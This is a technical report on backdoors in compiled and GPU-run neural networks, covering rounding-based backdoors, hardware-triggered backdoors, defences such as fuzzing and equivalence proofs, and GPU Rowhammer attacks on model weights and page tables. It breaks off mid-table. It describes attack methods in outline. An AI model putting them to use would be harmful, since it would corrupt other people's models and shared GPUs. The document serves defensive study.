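
An attacker who supplies the model can deliberately create a near tie. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), Möller, Imgrund and colleagues altered a model so that it classified a chosen picture correctly on one GPU and wrongly on another. The choice of GPU activates the backdoor, with no special trigger in the input.

Different GPUs use different kernels for the same operation, and these may add numbers in different orders. The researchers illustrate this with a table of 10,000 numbers, each equal to 0.01. The sum of their squares is exactly 1, but an Nvidia A100 returned about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905.

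To create the backdoor, the attacker first retrains the model until the chosen picture's two highest scores are almost equal. They then make many slightly different copies of the model by rearranging its weights or flipping a few bits, until they find one that gives different predictions on the two GPUs. Rearranging the weights doesn't affect the mathematical result, but it changes the order of the additions.

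The researchers tried this with three image classifiers and five Nvidia GPU set-ups. With FP32 weights, the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time on average for nearly every model and set-up. The exception was ResNet-18 on two set-ups, an A100 and a partition of an A100, whose results were identical down to the last bit. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original accuracy.

This attack is much narrower than DcL-BD, because it affects only pictures the attacker has chosen in advance. The researchers could include up to four in one model with a success rate above 50%, but with five the attack became ineffective. Its main advantage is that it is hard to detect. If a company tested its software on one kind of GPU and served customers on another, an engineer who repeated a failed prediction on a test machine would get the correct answer.

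### Fine-tuning as a defence

Fine-tuning on clean data changes the weights and may disrupt the calculations these backdoors depend on. Chen and colleagues tried it on three of their models. The table shows the attack success rate after compilation.

| Model | Clean model | DcL-BD model | DcL-BD model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 9.95% | 100% | 24.43% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 9.95% | 100% | 18.39% |
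| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.10% | 99.99% | 4.78% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect, but the attack still succeeded at about two to four times the clean baseline rate. Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning alone is not enough, and note that it needs labelled data and considerable computing power. After fine-tuning, they also still found 88, 98 and 126 natural triggers in the three models. This is unsurprising, since fine-tuning can move the boundaries between categories but cannot remove them, and some pictures will always be close to a boundary.

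Other rounding attacks were easier to remove. Möller and colleagues found that a single step of fine-tuning reduced the success rate of the hardware-triggered backdoors to 5.98% for a Vision Transformer, 0.34% for ResNet-18 and zero for EfficientNet. Those backdoors depend on an almost exact tie for one picture, which nearly any change to the weights will break. DcL-BD trains the later layers to recognise the trigger's effect across many pictures, which may explain why its backdoor partly survives fine-tuning.

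Wang and colleagues reported that fine-tuning the language models reduced the attack success rate under TorchInductor to 2% or less. Fine-tuning was much less reliable under 8-bit quantisation, where the attack still succeeded about half the time in two of the seven models. Quantisation changes the values more than TorchInductor does, so small adjustments to the weights are less likely to remove the difference that the backdoor uses.

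The same researchers tested two defences that do not require retraining. Adding slight random noise to the inputs reduced the backdoor's average success rate under TorchInductor from 85.0% to 47.1%, but had almost no effect on one of the Qwen models. Using more precise arithmetic reduced the rate only to 77.1%, but made the backdoor much less stealthy because the trigger now worked without optimisation too. The share of triggered inputs that the unoptimised model answered correctly fell from 89.1% to 23.0%. A tester would still have to know or guess the trigger to notice this.

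Hardware-triggered backdoors also kept working after some routine changes to how a model runs. Möller and colleagues found that processing several inputs together disabled some of the backdoors but left others almost fully effective. Success rates were still about 10 to 25% when FP32 models ran partly in a less precise format. Operators therefore cannot rely on everyday differences between machines to disable such backdoors.

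Checking the compiler would not solve the problem either. Existing verification methods check mainly for logical errors, and DcL-BD relies only on the rounding differences that a correct compiler produces.

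## Checking that a compiled model still does what the original did

ImpNet makes the compiled program compute a different formula when the trigger is present, whereas DcL-BD relies only on rounding, so a method that catches one attack may miss the other. Most available methods were designed to find accidental bugs.

### Testing compilers with random models

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of random inputs and looking for failures. A compiler's input is a model, so a fuzzer for machine learning compilers has to generate models. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *NNSmith*, describe a fuzzer that works in three steps:

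1. It generates a random computation graph.
2. It compiles the graph, and also runs it in PyTorch without compiling it.
3. It gives both versions the same weights and inputs, and compares their outputs.

Choosing operations and numbers purely at random would waste most of the tests. Compilers reject graphs that combine tables of incompatible sizes, so NNSmith uses a constraint solver to choose operations that fit together. Random numbers also gave infinite or undefined values in 56.8% of models with 20 operations. Such values make a comparison meaningless, so NNSmith uses gradients to adjust the numbers until the infinite or undefined values disappear, and succeeds for 98% of models.

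In seven months, Liu and colleagues found 72 bugs: 40 in TVM, 12 in ONNX Runtime, 10 in TensorRT and 10 in the PyTorch code that exports models. Crashes accounted for 55 of them and wrong results for the other 17. In one of those 17, TVM in effect simplified ⌊a / i⌋ × i to a, where the brackets mean rounding down. For a = 7 and i = 2, the correct result is 3 × 2 = 6, but the simplified formula gives 7. The survey *Deep Learning Library Testing* (2024) lists another 49 bugs found by a fuzzer that alters TVM's lower-level representation directly.

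Testing still misses many bugs. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, studied 116 confirmed bugs that made torch.compile produce wrong results without an error message. One such bug prevented the language model OLMo from training properly. Five existing testing tools together detected only 33.8% of the bugs in a benchmark. They found none of the bugs that arise when torch.compile captures the graph, because these often come from operations that do no arithmetic, which the tools do not generate. Li and colleagues then had a language model rewrite existing tests to resemble known bugs. This exposed 23 new bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed.

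Fuzzing is even less likely to expose a malicious compiler. The random inputs would not contain ImpNet's trigger, so the compiled model's outputs would match the original's. An attacker could also make the compiler recognise one particular model and tamper with no others, as Thompson's compiler recognised the login program.

Metamorphic testing checks a compiler without needing a second program that gives the right answer. The tester changes a model in a way that should not affect its output, such as by adding a branch that always produces zero, then compiles both versions and compares their outputs. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Learning Compilers* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea in a tool called MT-DLComp. According to Chen and colleagues, the tool reveals numerical differences that compilers introduce, but its creators did not explore the consequences for security. ImpNet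 passes such a test. With DcL-BD, the changed graph might lead the compiler to fuse different operations, which could disable the backdoor in one version, but a tester would notice only if the test inputs included the trigger.

Other tools help engineers find where a numerical difference begins. *Detecting Numerical Deviations in Deep Learning Models Introduced by the TVM Compiler* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes one that traces differences to particular steps of TVM's compilation. The tool would help investigate a suspected attack, but the investigator first needs an input that reveals the difference.

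### Why a tolerance hides a rounding attack

A tester has to decide how large a difference between the original and compiled models' outputs counts as an error. Even correct compilers change the last digits, so Liu and colleagues use a high tolerance to avoid false alarms.

Liu and colleagues give an example in which a tiny difference becomes a large one. The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a large input, the compiled program may round the result to exactly 1, while the original gives a value just below 1. If the next operation rounds down to a whole number, the results become 1 and 0. They regard this as a false alarm and note that testers can easily filter out such patterns.

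DcL-BD works in much the same way. A rounding difference moves a value across a threshold, and later layers amplify the effect. A tester who discards every such case as a false alarm may discard evidence of an attack.

Checking each layer separately does not solve the problem. Suppose the tester accepts a difference of up to τ in one layer, and the later layers multiply it by K. The final scores can then differ by

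K × τ

In the earlier example, four layers each multiplied a value by 100, so K was 100 million. A tolerance of only 0.0000001 would allow a difference of 10 in the final scores. The attack began with two neighbouring FP32 numbers, 1 and 1.00000012, so the tester could reject that difference only by rejecting any difference at all. Chen and colleagues found differences between about 10^(−12) and 10^(−6) in the outputs of clean models, so ordinary compilation would fail this test.

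Comparing only the final scores would expose DcL-BD even with a generous tolerance, but again only on an input with the trigger.

### Measuring how often predictions change

A tester who compares predictions instead of scores doesn't have to choose a tolerance. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach and adds a statistical guarantee. It defines p as the probability that the original and compiled models give different predictions for an input drawn at random from a chosen distribution. The method accepts the compiled model if the evidence shows that p is at most a limit θ, and rejects it if the evidence shows that p is above θ by more than a set margin. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. The user also sets the maximum probability of a wrong verdict.

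A few successful tests prove little. If compilation changes 1% of predictions, the probability of seeing no change in 100 random tests is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with 99% confidence, a tester needs about 4,600 tests with no changes. ProCerDCL used a median of 13,312 tests at this limit, mainly because it can stop after any test and has to allow for checking the results repeatedly.

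Li and colleagues tested 21 combinations of network and dataset with TorchInductor and TensorRT. For each combination, they took 20 pictures and made many slightly altered copies of each. Of the 840 checks, the method accepted 817, rejected 4 and was inconclusive for 19.

The researchers also simulated a compiler that miscalculates the weights of one layer in ResNet-18. They compared ordinary testing on 1,000 pictures with checks on the altered copies of 30 pictures.

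| Relative error in the layer's weights | Predictions changed in 1,000 ordinary tests | Accepted | Inconclusive | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0 | 26 | 4 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| 20% | 1 | 9 | 5 | 16 |
| 50% | 3 | 7 | 3 | 20 |
| 120% | 18 | 7 | 0 | 23 |

Ordinary test pictures barely reveal even a 20% error, because most lie far from the boundary between two categories. Altered copies of these pictures reveal errors better because some lie closer to a boundary.

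ProCerDCL also detected two real bugs in Torch-TensorRT, which connects PyTorch to TensorRT, though ordinary testing would have found them too. One bug made the compiled program resample pictures more crudely, which changed 52 of 10,000 ordinary predictions. ProCerDCL rejected that program around all 30 pictures tested. The other bug changed 1,942 of 10,000 predictions, but its effects were uneven. ProCerDCL rejected the program around 21 pictures, accepted it around 3 and was inconclusive for 6.

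ProCerDCL measures accidental changes well, but its guarantee covers only the chosen distribution of inputs. Slightly altered photographs will almost never contain ImpNet's 300-bit pattern, so the method would accept the infected program. That verdict would be correct, because p is tiny for those inputs. A stricter limit would not help much and would require far more tests. With θ at 0.01%, checks of ResNet-18 under TorchInductor took an average of about 2 million tests per picture.

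### Proving that two programs are equivalent

A proof can cover every input, including those that contain an unknown trigger. Translation validation uses proof to check one compilation at a time. A separate program, the validator, compares the model before and after compilation, so nobody has to prove the whole compiler correct.

Many validators use an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. The validator asks the solver whether there is any input x for which

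M(x) ≠ C(x)

If the solver proves that no input makes the two programs give different outputs, they are equivalent. If there is such an input, the solver can return it as a counterexample. Suppose the original program computes x + 1 for a 32-bit whole number, and the compiled one does the same but returns 0 when x is 123,456,789. A single random test has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of finding this input. The solver can derive it directly from the condition in the program.

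This would be a strong defence against ImpNet, because the counterexample would be an input containing the trigger. The validator would have to be independent of the infected compiler and check everything down to the finished machine code. Otherwise the attacker could insert the backdoor after the last check.

Existing tools for machine learning compilers cover much less. Bang and colleagues published an SMT-based validator in 2022 for MLIR, a framework for building such compilers, but Chen and colleagues write that it supports only a limited set of well-known compilation steps. Li and colleagues list several other tools that verify individual transformations. TASO and PET check graph rewrites, ATL checks changes to how a program schedules its calculations, and TensorRight checks rewriting rules for tables of any size. Proving that a compiler's official rules are correct would not stop an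 attacker who adds a step outside them.

A checker can also test equivalence with exact arithmetic on random whole numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime number q. Formulas that use only addition and multiplication are polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at a random point with a probability of at most d / q. For d = 10 and a q of about 2 billion, this limit is about one in 200 million, so a few tests are nearly as good as a proof. The method does not work for a backdoor like ImpNet's, which checks whether a number has one exact value. In this arithmetic, a polynomial that makes such a check has degree q − 1, so the limit is nearly 1 and the test no longer gives a useful guarantee.

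Large programs are a problem for SMT solvers. LLVM is a general compiler framework that machine learning compilers can use to generate machine code. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) reports that Alive2, a leading validator for LLVM, can run out of time on long instruction sequences, large numbers of bits and complex formulas. The paper introduces Trivet, which has a language model write the proof and the proof checker Lean verify it. The user does not have to trust the language model, because Lean rejects faulty proofs. Trivet checks LLVM's transformations but not the earlier steps in which a machine learning compiler rewrites the graph.

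Clifford and colleagues mention two further limits of proofs. The tools that check a proof are programs too, so someone has to establish that they are trustworthy. A correct optimisation can also remove a security measure. For example, a compiler that deletes the instructions protecting a GPU against the LeftoverLocals leak still produces an equivalent program.

### What a proof would need to say about rounding

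Proofs of equivalence are much simpler if they treat the model's numbers as real numbers, with unlimited precision. The order of additions then makes no difference, and the toy network that Chen and colleagues compiled is exactly equal to its fused version. Such a proof is valid, but it does not cover the rounding differences that DcL-BD exploits.

A validator that required identical FP32 results would reject most compiled models, because ordinary optimisations change the rounding. A more useful proof would have to show how far the compiled model's results can differ from the original's.

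Such a proof can start from the error in a single operation. Barring extremely large or small results, the hardware's answer for an FP32 addition or multiplication is the exact answer times (1 + δ), where δ is between −u and u and

u = 2^(−24) ≈ 0.00000006

Now consider a sum of n products, and let S be the sum of their absolute values. Whatever order the program uses, its error is at most about n × u × S. Two programs that use different orders can therefore differ by at most about

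2 × n × u × S

The first convolution of ResNet-18 adds 147 products for each output value. If S is 10, the difference is at most about 0.00018.

The proof then has to follow this difference through the rest of the network. Let L be the largest sum of absolute weights that contribute to any one value in the next layer. If the incoming values differ by at most E, the outgoing values differ by at most

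L × E + r

where r covers the new rounding errors. ReLU does not increase the difference. With L = 10 in each of ten layers, a difference of 0.00018 could grow to 1.8 million. This limit is far larger than the differences researchers have measured, because it assumes that every error pushes the result in the same direction.

For a single input, the compiled model is certain to choose the same class as the original if the highest score leads the second-highest by more than 2E, where E is now the most that any final score can differ between the two models. At worst, the highest score falls by E and the second-highest rises by E, which is not enough to reverse their order. No such proof can cover every input of an ordinary classifier, because some inputs produce near ties, like the natural triggers that Chen and colleagues found.

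A valid limit for a DcL-BD model must include the large difference that the trigger causes, so the proof would fail for inputs with the trigger. But with limits as loose as these, it would also fail for many inputs to clean models, so we would learn little from a failure. A practical method would need much tighter limits based on the values that can occur in the network. Tools such as ReluDiff and NeuroDiff already calculate how far the outputs of two networks can differ. Chen and colleagues leave formal verification of the rounding differences between a model and its compiled version to future work.

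### Checking the finished program

Until such proofs exist, a defender can run backdoor detectors on the compiled program. This is a sensible precaution because DcL-BD behaves like a conventional backdoor after compilation, but the detectors' success rate against it is unknown.

If a detector needs gradients, the defender can estimate them by changing one input number at a time. For a picture of 150,528 numbers, one estimate takes about 150,000 predictions, or more than seven minutes at 3 milliseconds each. The detector may need hundreds of estimates.

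STRIP needs only the compiled model's outputs, but it would probably miss ImpNet. STRIP alters an input in many ways and treats unusually stable outputs as a sign of a backdoor. Most of these changes would destroy ImpNet's exact trigger, so the outputs would vary as they do for a clean image.

Another option is to compile the model with two independent compilers and compare the answers while the model is in use. If only one compiler contains ImpNet, an input with the trigger will produce different answers. The comparison would also catch the DcL-BD model that Chen and colleagues prepared for torch.compile on a GPU, because its backdoor almost never worked with the other compilers. It would miss their VGG19 model, whose backdoor worked in every setting they tested, because all the compiled versions would give the attacker's answer.

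The original model, run in PyTorch without compilation, is therefore a better reference for detecting DcL-BD. It also avoids the problem that two compilers may share components. TorchInductor and TVM, for example, can both use LLVM to generate CPU code.

Running both the original and compiled models at least doubles the computation, and the original may be much slower. Checking only a sample of requests takes less computation but could easily miss a rare trigger. Even clean models also disagreed with their compiled versions on up to six in 10,000 ordinary pictures, so a service with a million requests a day might get up to 600 false alarms daily.

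The size of the difference can help sort these alarms. Ordinary rounding changes a prediction only when two scores are almost equal. If the two versions give different answers with high confidence, an attack or a serious bug is more likely. This rule works less well against an attacker who creates near ties, as in the hardware-triggered backdoors.

### Reproducible builds and signed tools

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets exactly the same file. If a model's build is reproducible, a user who downloads the compiled version could compile the original model and compare the two files. A backdoor added by the distributor's compiler would show up as a difference, as long as the user's own compiler was clean.

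Machine learning compilers make this difficult because they often choose kernels by measuring their speed, and a small change in timing can change the choice. The publisher would have to record these choices, along with the compiler version, the settings and the type of GPU, so that someone else could repeat them.

Reproducible builds do not detect a flaw that everyone shares, because users with the same infected compiler will all produce the same infected program. Rebuilding the compiler with a second, independent one can detect an attack like Thompson's. The user compiles the official compiler's source with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the build is reproducible, the final program should match the official compiler exactly. A mismatch suggests that one of the compilers has added something.

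DcL-BD would pass all these checks, because it uses an official compiler and everyone would get the same file. A backdoor in the compiler's published source code would pass them too.

A digital signature lets users confirm that nobody has changed a compiler since its publisher released it, but not that the publisher's own copy was clean. The signature also may not cover extensions. Clifford and colleagues point out that MLIR lets users add components from outside the main project, which could be malicious. They argue that users need to know the origin of everything involved, including the data, the architecture, the compiler and the hardware specification. Even if users know all this, an attacker may replace the approved program on the machine that runs it. Attestation is meant to detect such a replacement.

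### Kernels that always round the same way

The most direct defence against rounding attacks is to remove the differences in rounding, which are common in practice. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* reports tests on 75 platforms, in which the same model and input gave inconsistent results across platforms and sometimes on a single platform. On CPUs, the main cause was how programs used instructions that process several numbers at once. On GPUs, it was the choice of convolution algorithm at runtime.

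The number of inputs a server processes together can also affect the result. When Li and colleagues processed inputs one at a time instead of in batches of 256, TensorRT changed 4 of 25,088 predictions for one network and 1 of 25,600 for another. No predictions changed when they repeated the same batch ten times or rearranged the inputs within it. TensorRT chooses different kernels for different batch sizes, so on a busy server, a user's answer could depend on how many other people are sending requests.

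Engineers can prevent this by using the same kernel and the same order of additions for every batch size. This makes the model slower, because the best way to divide a calculation among the GPU's processing units depends on the calculation's size. The timings for ResNet-18 give a rough idea of how much slower a fixed choice can be, since always using the library routine would have made one convolution take 2.3 times as long.

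To stop DcL-BD, the compiled program has to match the model that the defender tested, down to the last bit. Consistent rounding is not enough, because the backdoor becomes more reliable if the compiled program always rounds the same way but differently from the original.

A compiler could reproduce the original model's results exactly by keeping every rounding step and the order of every sum. It would have to give up optimisations such as folding batch normalisation into the weights, but it could still fuse many simple operations, since a fused kernel can do the same arithmetic with fewer memory reads and writes. Wen and colleagues' eightfold speed-up for a chain of simple operations may therefore be largely compatible with exact results. Large sums are harder to speed up, because the compiler could no longer rearrange them to suit the chip.

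Preventing hardware-triggered backdoors would also require a model to give identical results on different GPUs. Möller and colleagues' findings suggest this would work, since their attack on ResNet-18 failed between the two set-ups that gave identical results.

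## July 2025: Rowhammer reaches GPU memory and Nvidia recommends error correction

For five years after Yao and colleagues attacked neural networks in ordinary computer memory, nobody showed that Rowhammer worked in a graphics card's own memory. A 2018 attack had used the graphics unit of a phone chip, but it flipped bits in the phone's ordinary memory.

Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto made their attack public in July 2025 and presented the paper, *GPUHammer*, at the USENIX Security conference that August. Their program ran on an Nvidia RTX A6000 without administrator rights, flipped single bits in another program's model and reduced the model's accuracy to that of random guessing.

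### Why GPU memory looked hard to attack

A Rowhammer attacker needs to know which addresses belong to the same memory bank. Nvidia keeps this layout secret and hides physical addresses even from administrators. The Toronto researchers inferred the layout from timing, because two accesses take slightly longer when they compete for the same bank. They also had to allow for the different distances between the processor and its memory chips. Mapping a bank took about four hours. The driver gave a very large allocation the same physical memory after every restart, so the researchers could reuse the map.

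GPU memory is also slow to respond. A single access takes about 300 nanoseconds, roughly four times as long as on an ordinary processor. A program that waits for each access to finish can therefore make at most

32 milliseconds / 300 nanoseconds ≈ 107,000

activations in a 32-millisecond refresh period. If it has to spread them over 20 rows, each row gets about 5,000. The researchers later found that even the weakest cell on their card needed about 12,300.

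They got around this by running many threads at once. While one thread waited for its data, others made further requests, which raised the total to about 620,000 activations. The memory chips allow about 700,000.

The A6000 refreshed each row of memory about every 23 milliseconds, compared with every 32 to 64 in ordinary computer memory, which left little time for the attack. GDDR6 also appeared to contain an undocumented Rowhammer countermeasure like those in ordinary memory. The researchers overwhelmed it by accessing more rows than it could track, and timed their accesses to fit between refreshes so that it failed to track the same rows each time.

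### Eight flips in 1% of the memory

The researchers tested four memory banks of the A6000 for about 30 hours each, with error correction off. They found eight bit flips, each in a different row, with at least one in every bank. Six went from 0 to 1, the direction that can make a weight enormous.

Yao and colleagues had far more flippable bits to choose from, but the four tested banks hold only about 0.5 GB of the card's 48 GB. If the other banks are similar, the whole card has several hundred weak cells, though an attacker testing one bank at a time would need more than a year to find them all.

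The absence of flips on the A100 and the laptop RTX 3080 is weak evidence that those GPU models are safe. The researchers tested only one card of each type, partly because GPU memory is soldered in place, so testing more chips means buying more GPUs. Susceptibility varies between chips and with temperature. The A100's memory also corrects single errors internally, so the researchers may have missed some flips. Earlier laboratory tests had caused flips in HBM2, an older version of HBM, after about 20,000 activations, so HBM is not immune in principle.

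### How one flip ruined five image classifiers

To damage someone else's model, the attacker needs the model's weights to be stored in a weak cell. The researchers achieved this by exploiting the RAPIDS Memory Manager, a popular tool that immediately reallocates freed memory. They assumed that the GPU's programs used it. The attacker finds a weak cell in their own memory, then frees the small block that contains it. When the victim's program next asks for memory, it receives that block and may store weights there, while the attacker still owns the neighbouring rows.

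The attacker's and victim's programs took turns on the GPU. The researchers cite a scheduler whose turns last 250 milliseconds by default. That is about ten refresh periods, which is long enough to flip a bit. The victim's model weights stay in memory during the attacker's turn.

The attack targeted a PyTorch program running image classifiers with FP16 weights. The table shows their accuracy on ImageNet before the attack and after a bit flip in either of two weak memory cells. Random guessing would score 0.1%.

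| Model | Before | After a flip in one weak cell | After a flip in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 0.12% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Inception-v3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 0.10% |

Both cells happened to line up with the top exponent bit of whatever weight was stored there, the most damaging bit to flip. Two other cells lined up with mantissa bits and changed accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points. Each FP16 weight occupies two bytes and starts at an even address, so a weak cell always affects the same bit position in a weight. An attacker can move a different weight onto the cell but cannot choose which of its bits will flip. None of the eight flips hit the top exponent bit of an FP32 weight, so the attack did little harm to FP32 models. The researchers expected to find a suitable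 cell by testing more banks.

The figures in the table are the worst results from 50 attempts per model and cell, which took about half an hour. Each attempt put a randomly chosen weight on the weak cell. For one of the two damaging cells, two attempts were enough to remove 20% of the models' accuracy on average, and eight removed more than 99%. A real attacker would probably have to wait for the victim to load the model again before each new attempt.

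Unlike progressive bit search, the attack does not require knowing the model's weights, but the attacker can only ruin the model, not choose its answers. The attack also depends on the software that manages memory. CUDA's standard allocation function waits longer before reusing freed memory, and the researchers left attacks on it to future work.

### Nvidia's advice

The researchers informed Nvidia on 15 January 2025, and later the cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Nvidia responded publicly on 9 July, according to Nussbacher (2025) in *Nvidia warns its GPUs*. Nvidia's *Security Notice* (2025) describes Rowhammer as a problem for the whole memory industry. Nvidia added that the risk depends on the memory chip, the platform, its design and its settings (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). It mainly advised switching on system-level ECC, the error correction that the GPU's memory controller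 performs.

### How a code repairs a flipped bit

ECC adds check bits to each block of data. Suppose a block holds the four data bits 1011, which we can call d1 to d4. The memory adds three check bits, c1 to c3, and chooses each one so that its group contains an even number of ones:

- *Group 1:* d1, d2, d4 and c1
- *Group 2:* d1, d3, d4 and c2
- *Group 3:* d2, d3, d4 and c3

For 1011, this gives c1 = 0, c2 = 1 and c3 = 0. A last check bit, c0, makes the number of ones in the whole block even. The block already has four ones, so c0 is 0.

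When a program reads the data, the memory controller counts the ones again. An odd count means that something has changed.

| Flipped bits | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Whole block | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Even | Even | Even | Even | Returns 1011 |
| d2 | Odd | Even | Odd | Odd | Flips d2 back and returns 1011 |
| d2 and d3 | Odd | Odd | Even | Even | Reports an error it cannot repair |
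| d2, d3 and c3 | Odd | Odd | Odd | Odd | Wrongly flips d4 and returns 1100 |

If only d2 flips, groups 1 and 3 become odd. No other bit belongs to exactly those two groups, so the controller repairs d2. If d2 and d3 both flip, groups 1 and 2 become odd, just as they would if d1 alone had flipped. But the count for the whole block is still even, so the controller detects that more than one bit has changed. Three flips can look exactly like one. In the last row of the table, the controller flips d4, which was correct, and the program receives wrong data without a warning.

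This small code needs as many check bits as data bits, but larger blocks are more economical. With r groups, there are 2^r possible patterns of odd and even counts. The code needs one pattern for "no error" and one for each data bit and group check bit, so for k data bits

2^r ≥ k + r + 1

A block of 256 data bits needs nine groups and one check on the whole block, for a total of ten check bits. But a larger block is more likely to contain two weak cells.

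Lin and colleagues report in *GPUThor* that Nvidia's workstation GPUs appear to store two check bytes for every 32 bytes of data. Such an error-correcting code (ECC) would have repaired all eight bit flips in *GPUHammer*, because no two were in the same row. Nvidia's advice to use ECC was therefore sound for the attack known at the time, although a stronger attack got past ECC in 2026.

### What error correction costs, and which products have it

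ECC adds two check bytes to every 32 bytes of data, an overhead of 6.25%, or about 3 GB on a 48 GB card. The A6000 stores the check bytes in a separate part of its ordinary memory, so reading or writing data can require extra memory traffic. In the Toronto researchers' tests, ECC reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slowed machine learning programs by 3 to 10%. They considered this overhead reasonable, but it is also why systems with such cards usually leave ECC off.

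Newer kinds of memory have on-die ECC, which corrects errors inside the memory chip. It works automatically and users cannot turn it off, according to Slashdot's *NVIDIA Warns Its High-End GPUs May Be Vulnerable to Rowhammer Attacks*.

| Products | Error correction |
|---|---|
| Nvidia workstation cards with GDDR6, such as the RTX A6000 | Optional, and usually off |
| A100 and H100 with HBM, RTX 5090 with GDDR7 | On-die ECC, always on |
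| Most consumer GeForce cards with GDDR6 | Not available |
| AMD cards with GDDR6 | AMD supports an ECC feature |

Nvidia recommended system-level ECC for workstation and data-centre GPUs of the generations from Volta to Blackwell, according to Sims in *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. This does not help owners of cards without the setting. AMD responded to *GPUHammer* in December 2025 with a list of its GDDR6 products and said that its ECC feature would help protect them, but did not say which of them have it switched on. The Toronto researchers had reported bit flips only on an Nvidia card.

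Cloud customers may have less choice about ECC. Amazon and Google let customers switch it off on rented GPUs, according to *GPUHammer*, but when Lin and colleagues rented three other workstation models for *GPUThor*, the provider gave them no way to switch it on. Customers who rely on ECC therefore have reason to check whether it is on.

ECC corrects bit flips but does not prevent them. The Toronto researchers suggested having the driver assign different physical memory each time a program runs, so an attacker would have to map the banks again. Memory managers could also wait before reusing freed blocks, or reuse them in random order. Both measures would make it harder for an attacker to place a victim's weights on a weak cell, but they could slow programs or use more memory. A more fundamental solution would be memory that counts how often a program activates each row and refreshes the neighbouring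 rows before their bits flip. The standard for DDR5 computer memory already describes such a scheme, but adding it to GPU memory requires new chips.

### How often do attackers and victims share a GPU?

The attack on another user's model works only if the attacker's and victim's programs keep data in the same memory bank. This cannot happen when a customer has a whole GPU, or when Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the memory in hardware. The attacker needs a GPU that programs share without that division, usually through time-slicing.

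Time-slicing is widely available. Google Cloud offers it to customers who run containers on its machines, as described in *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE*. Red Hat's *About GPU time slicing* explains how to set it up in company clusters, with an example that divides one Nvidia T4 into four shares. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* calls time-sharing "common in cloud AI services" but gives no figures. It also notes that giving every customer a separate card would make computing time more expensive.

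Rafay's *Choosing the Right Fractional GPU Strategy for Cloud Providers* (2025) lists time-slicing as available on every Nvidia GPU, but MIG only on certain data-centre models. Owners of an A6000 who want to share it between users therefore cannot use MIG, which would block the attack.

However, Kubernetes, which Google's service uses to manage containers, normally assigns a whole GPU to each container. Google Cloud recommends time-sharing for work with idle periods, such as several users testing prototypes, and suggests MIG for running finished models. The customer chooses the sharing method when setting up the machines, so the programs on one GPU will usually belong to the same organisation. Rafay also advises GPU cloud providers to use MIG, because time-slicing isolates customers' performance poorly.

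Large language models are unlikely victims because they often fill one or more GPUs, leaving no memory for other users. A GPU running a small model is easier to share. The FP16 weights of ResNet-50, for example, take up about 51 million bytes, or 0.1% of the A6000's memory.

None of these publications measures how many GPUs are shared by strangers, so the size of the risk is uncertain. Providers' descriptions of their services suggest that an attacker could rarely reach an unrelated customer of a large cloud company. An attack is more likely on a university or company cluster, where the attacker could be a colleague or someone using a stolen account. The attacker may also be able to return to the same card there, which matters because every card has different weak cells and finding them takes many hours.

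OSG (2026) coordinates a pool of shared research computers in the United States. After the stronger attack appeared, it told the institutions that supply the machines to address the risk first on GPUs with several users, cards with GDDR6 memory and systems where users can run any program they like. The pool had previously included A10 and RTX 2080 Ti cards, which both use GDDR6, though Nvidia had not confirmed that either was vulnerable.

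## 2026: attacks reach GPU page tables and get past error correction

The attack in *GPUHammer* could change only a weight that happened to lie on a weak memory cell. In April 2026, three research teams showed that the same kind of bit flip does far more damage in a page table, which controls what memory a program can reach. Their attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, each let a program without administrator rights read and write any part of the GPU's memory (The Hacker News, 2026).

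### Why a flip in a page table is worse than one in a weight

Most of a page table entry holds the number of the physical page that a virtual page maps to. The rest includes a few settings, one of which indicates whether that physical page is in GPU or host memory.

Suppose an entry links one of the attacker's addresses to physical page 1,024, which is 10000000000 in binary. Flipping the fourth bit from the right adds 8, so the entry now refers to page 1,032, which is 16 MB further on if pages are 2 MB. The same address now leads to a page that the driver did not map it to.

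Access to one random page is of little use to the attacker. But if page 1,032 contains another of the attacker's own page tables, the attacker can use ordinary writes to point that table's entries at any page in GPU memory, with no further bit flips.

An attacker who controls a GPU page table can overwrite any weight with any value, copy the weights, or change the machine code of the kernels. This removes most of the limits of the 2025 attack, which could flip only certain bits, did little harm to FP32 models, and did not let the attacker choose a model's answers. Time-slicing and the Multi-Process Service do not prevent this, because both rely on page tables to keep programs apart.

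The driver normally stores page tables well away from programs' data, so all three teams had to find ways to make it put them close to that data. The flip also has to hit the right part of a page table entry. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues found 34 bit flips in six memory banks of an RTX A6000, but only nine were suitable. Finding each suitable flip took about three hours, while the attack itself took an average of 17 seconds.

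### The three attacks compared

All three attacks worked on the A6000 with ECC off. The other cards that researchers tested varied by attack, and only some of the attacks could get past the IOMMU, the hardware that limits the GPU's access to the host's memory.

| | GPUBreach | GDDRHammer | GeForge |
|---|---|---|---|
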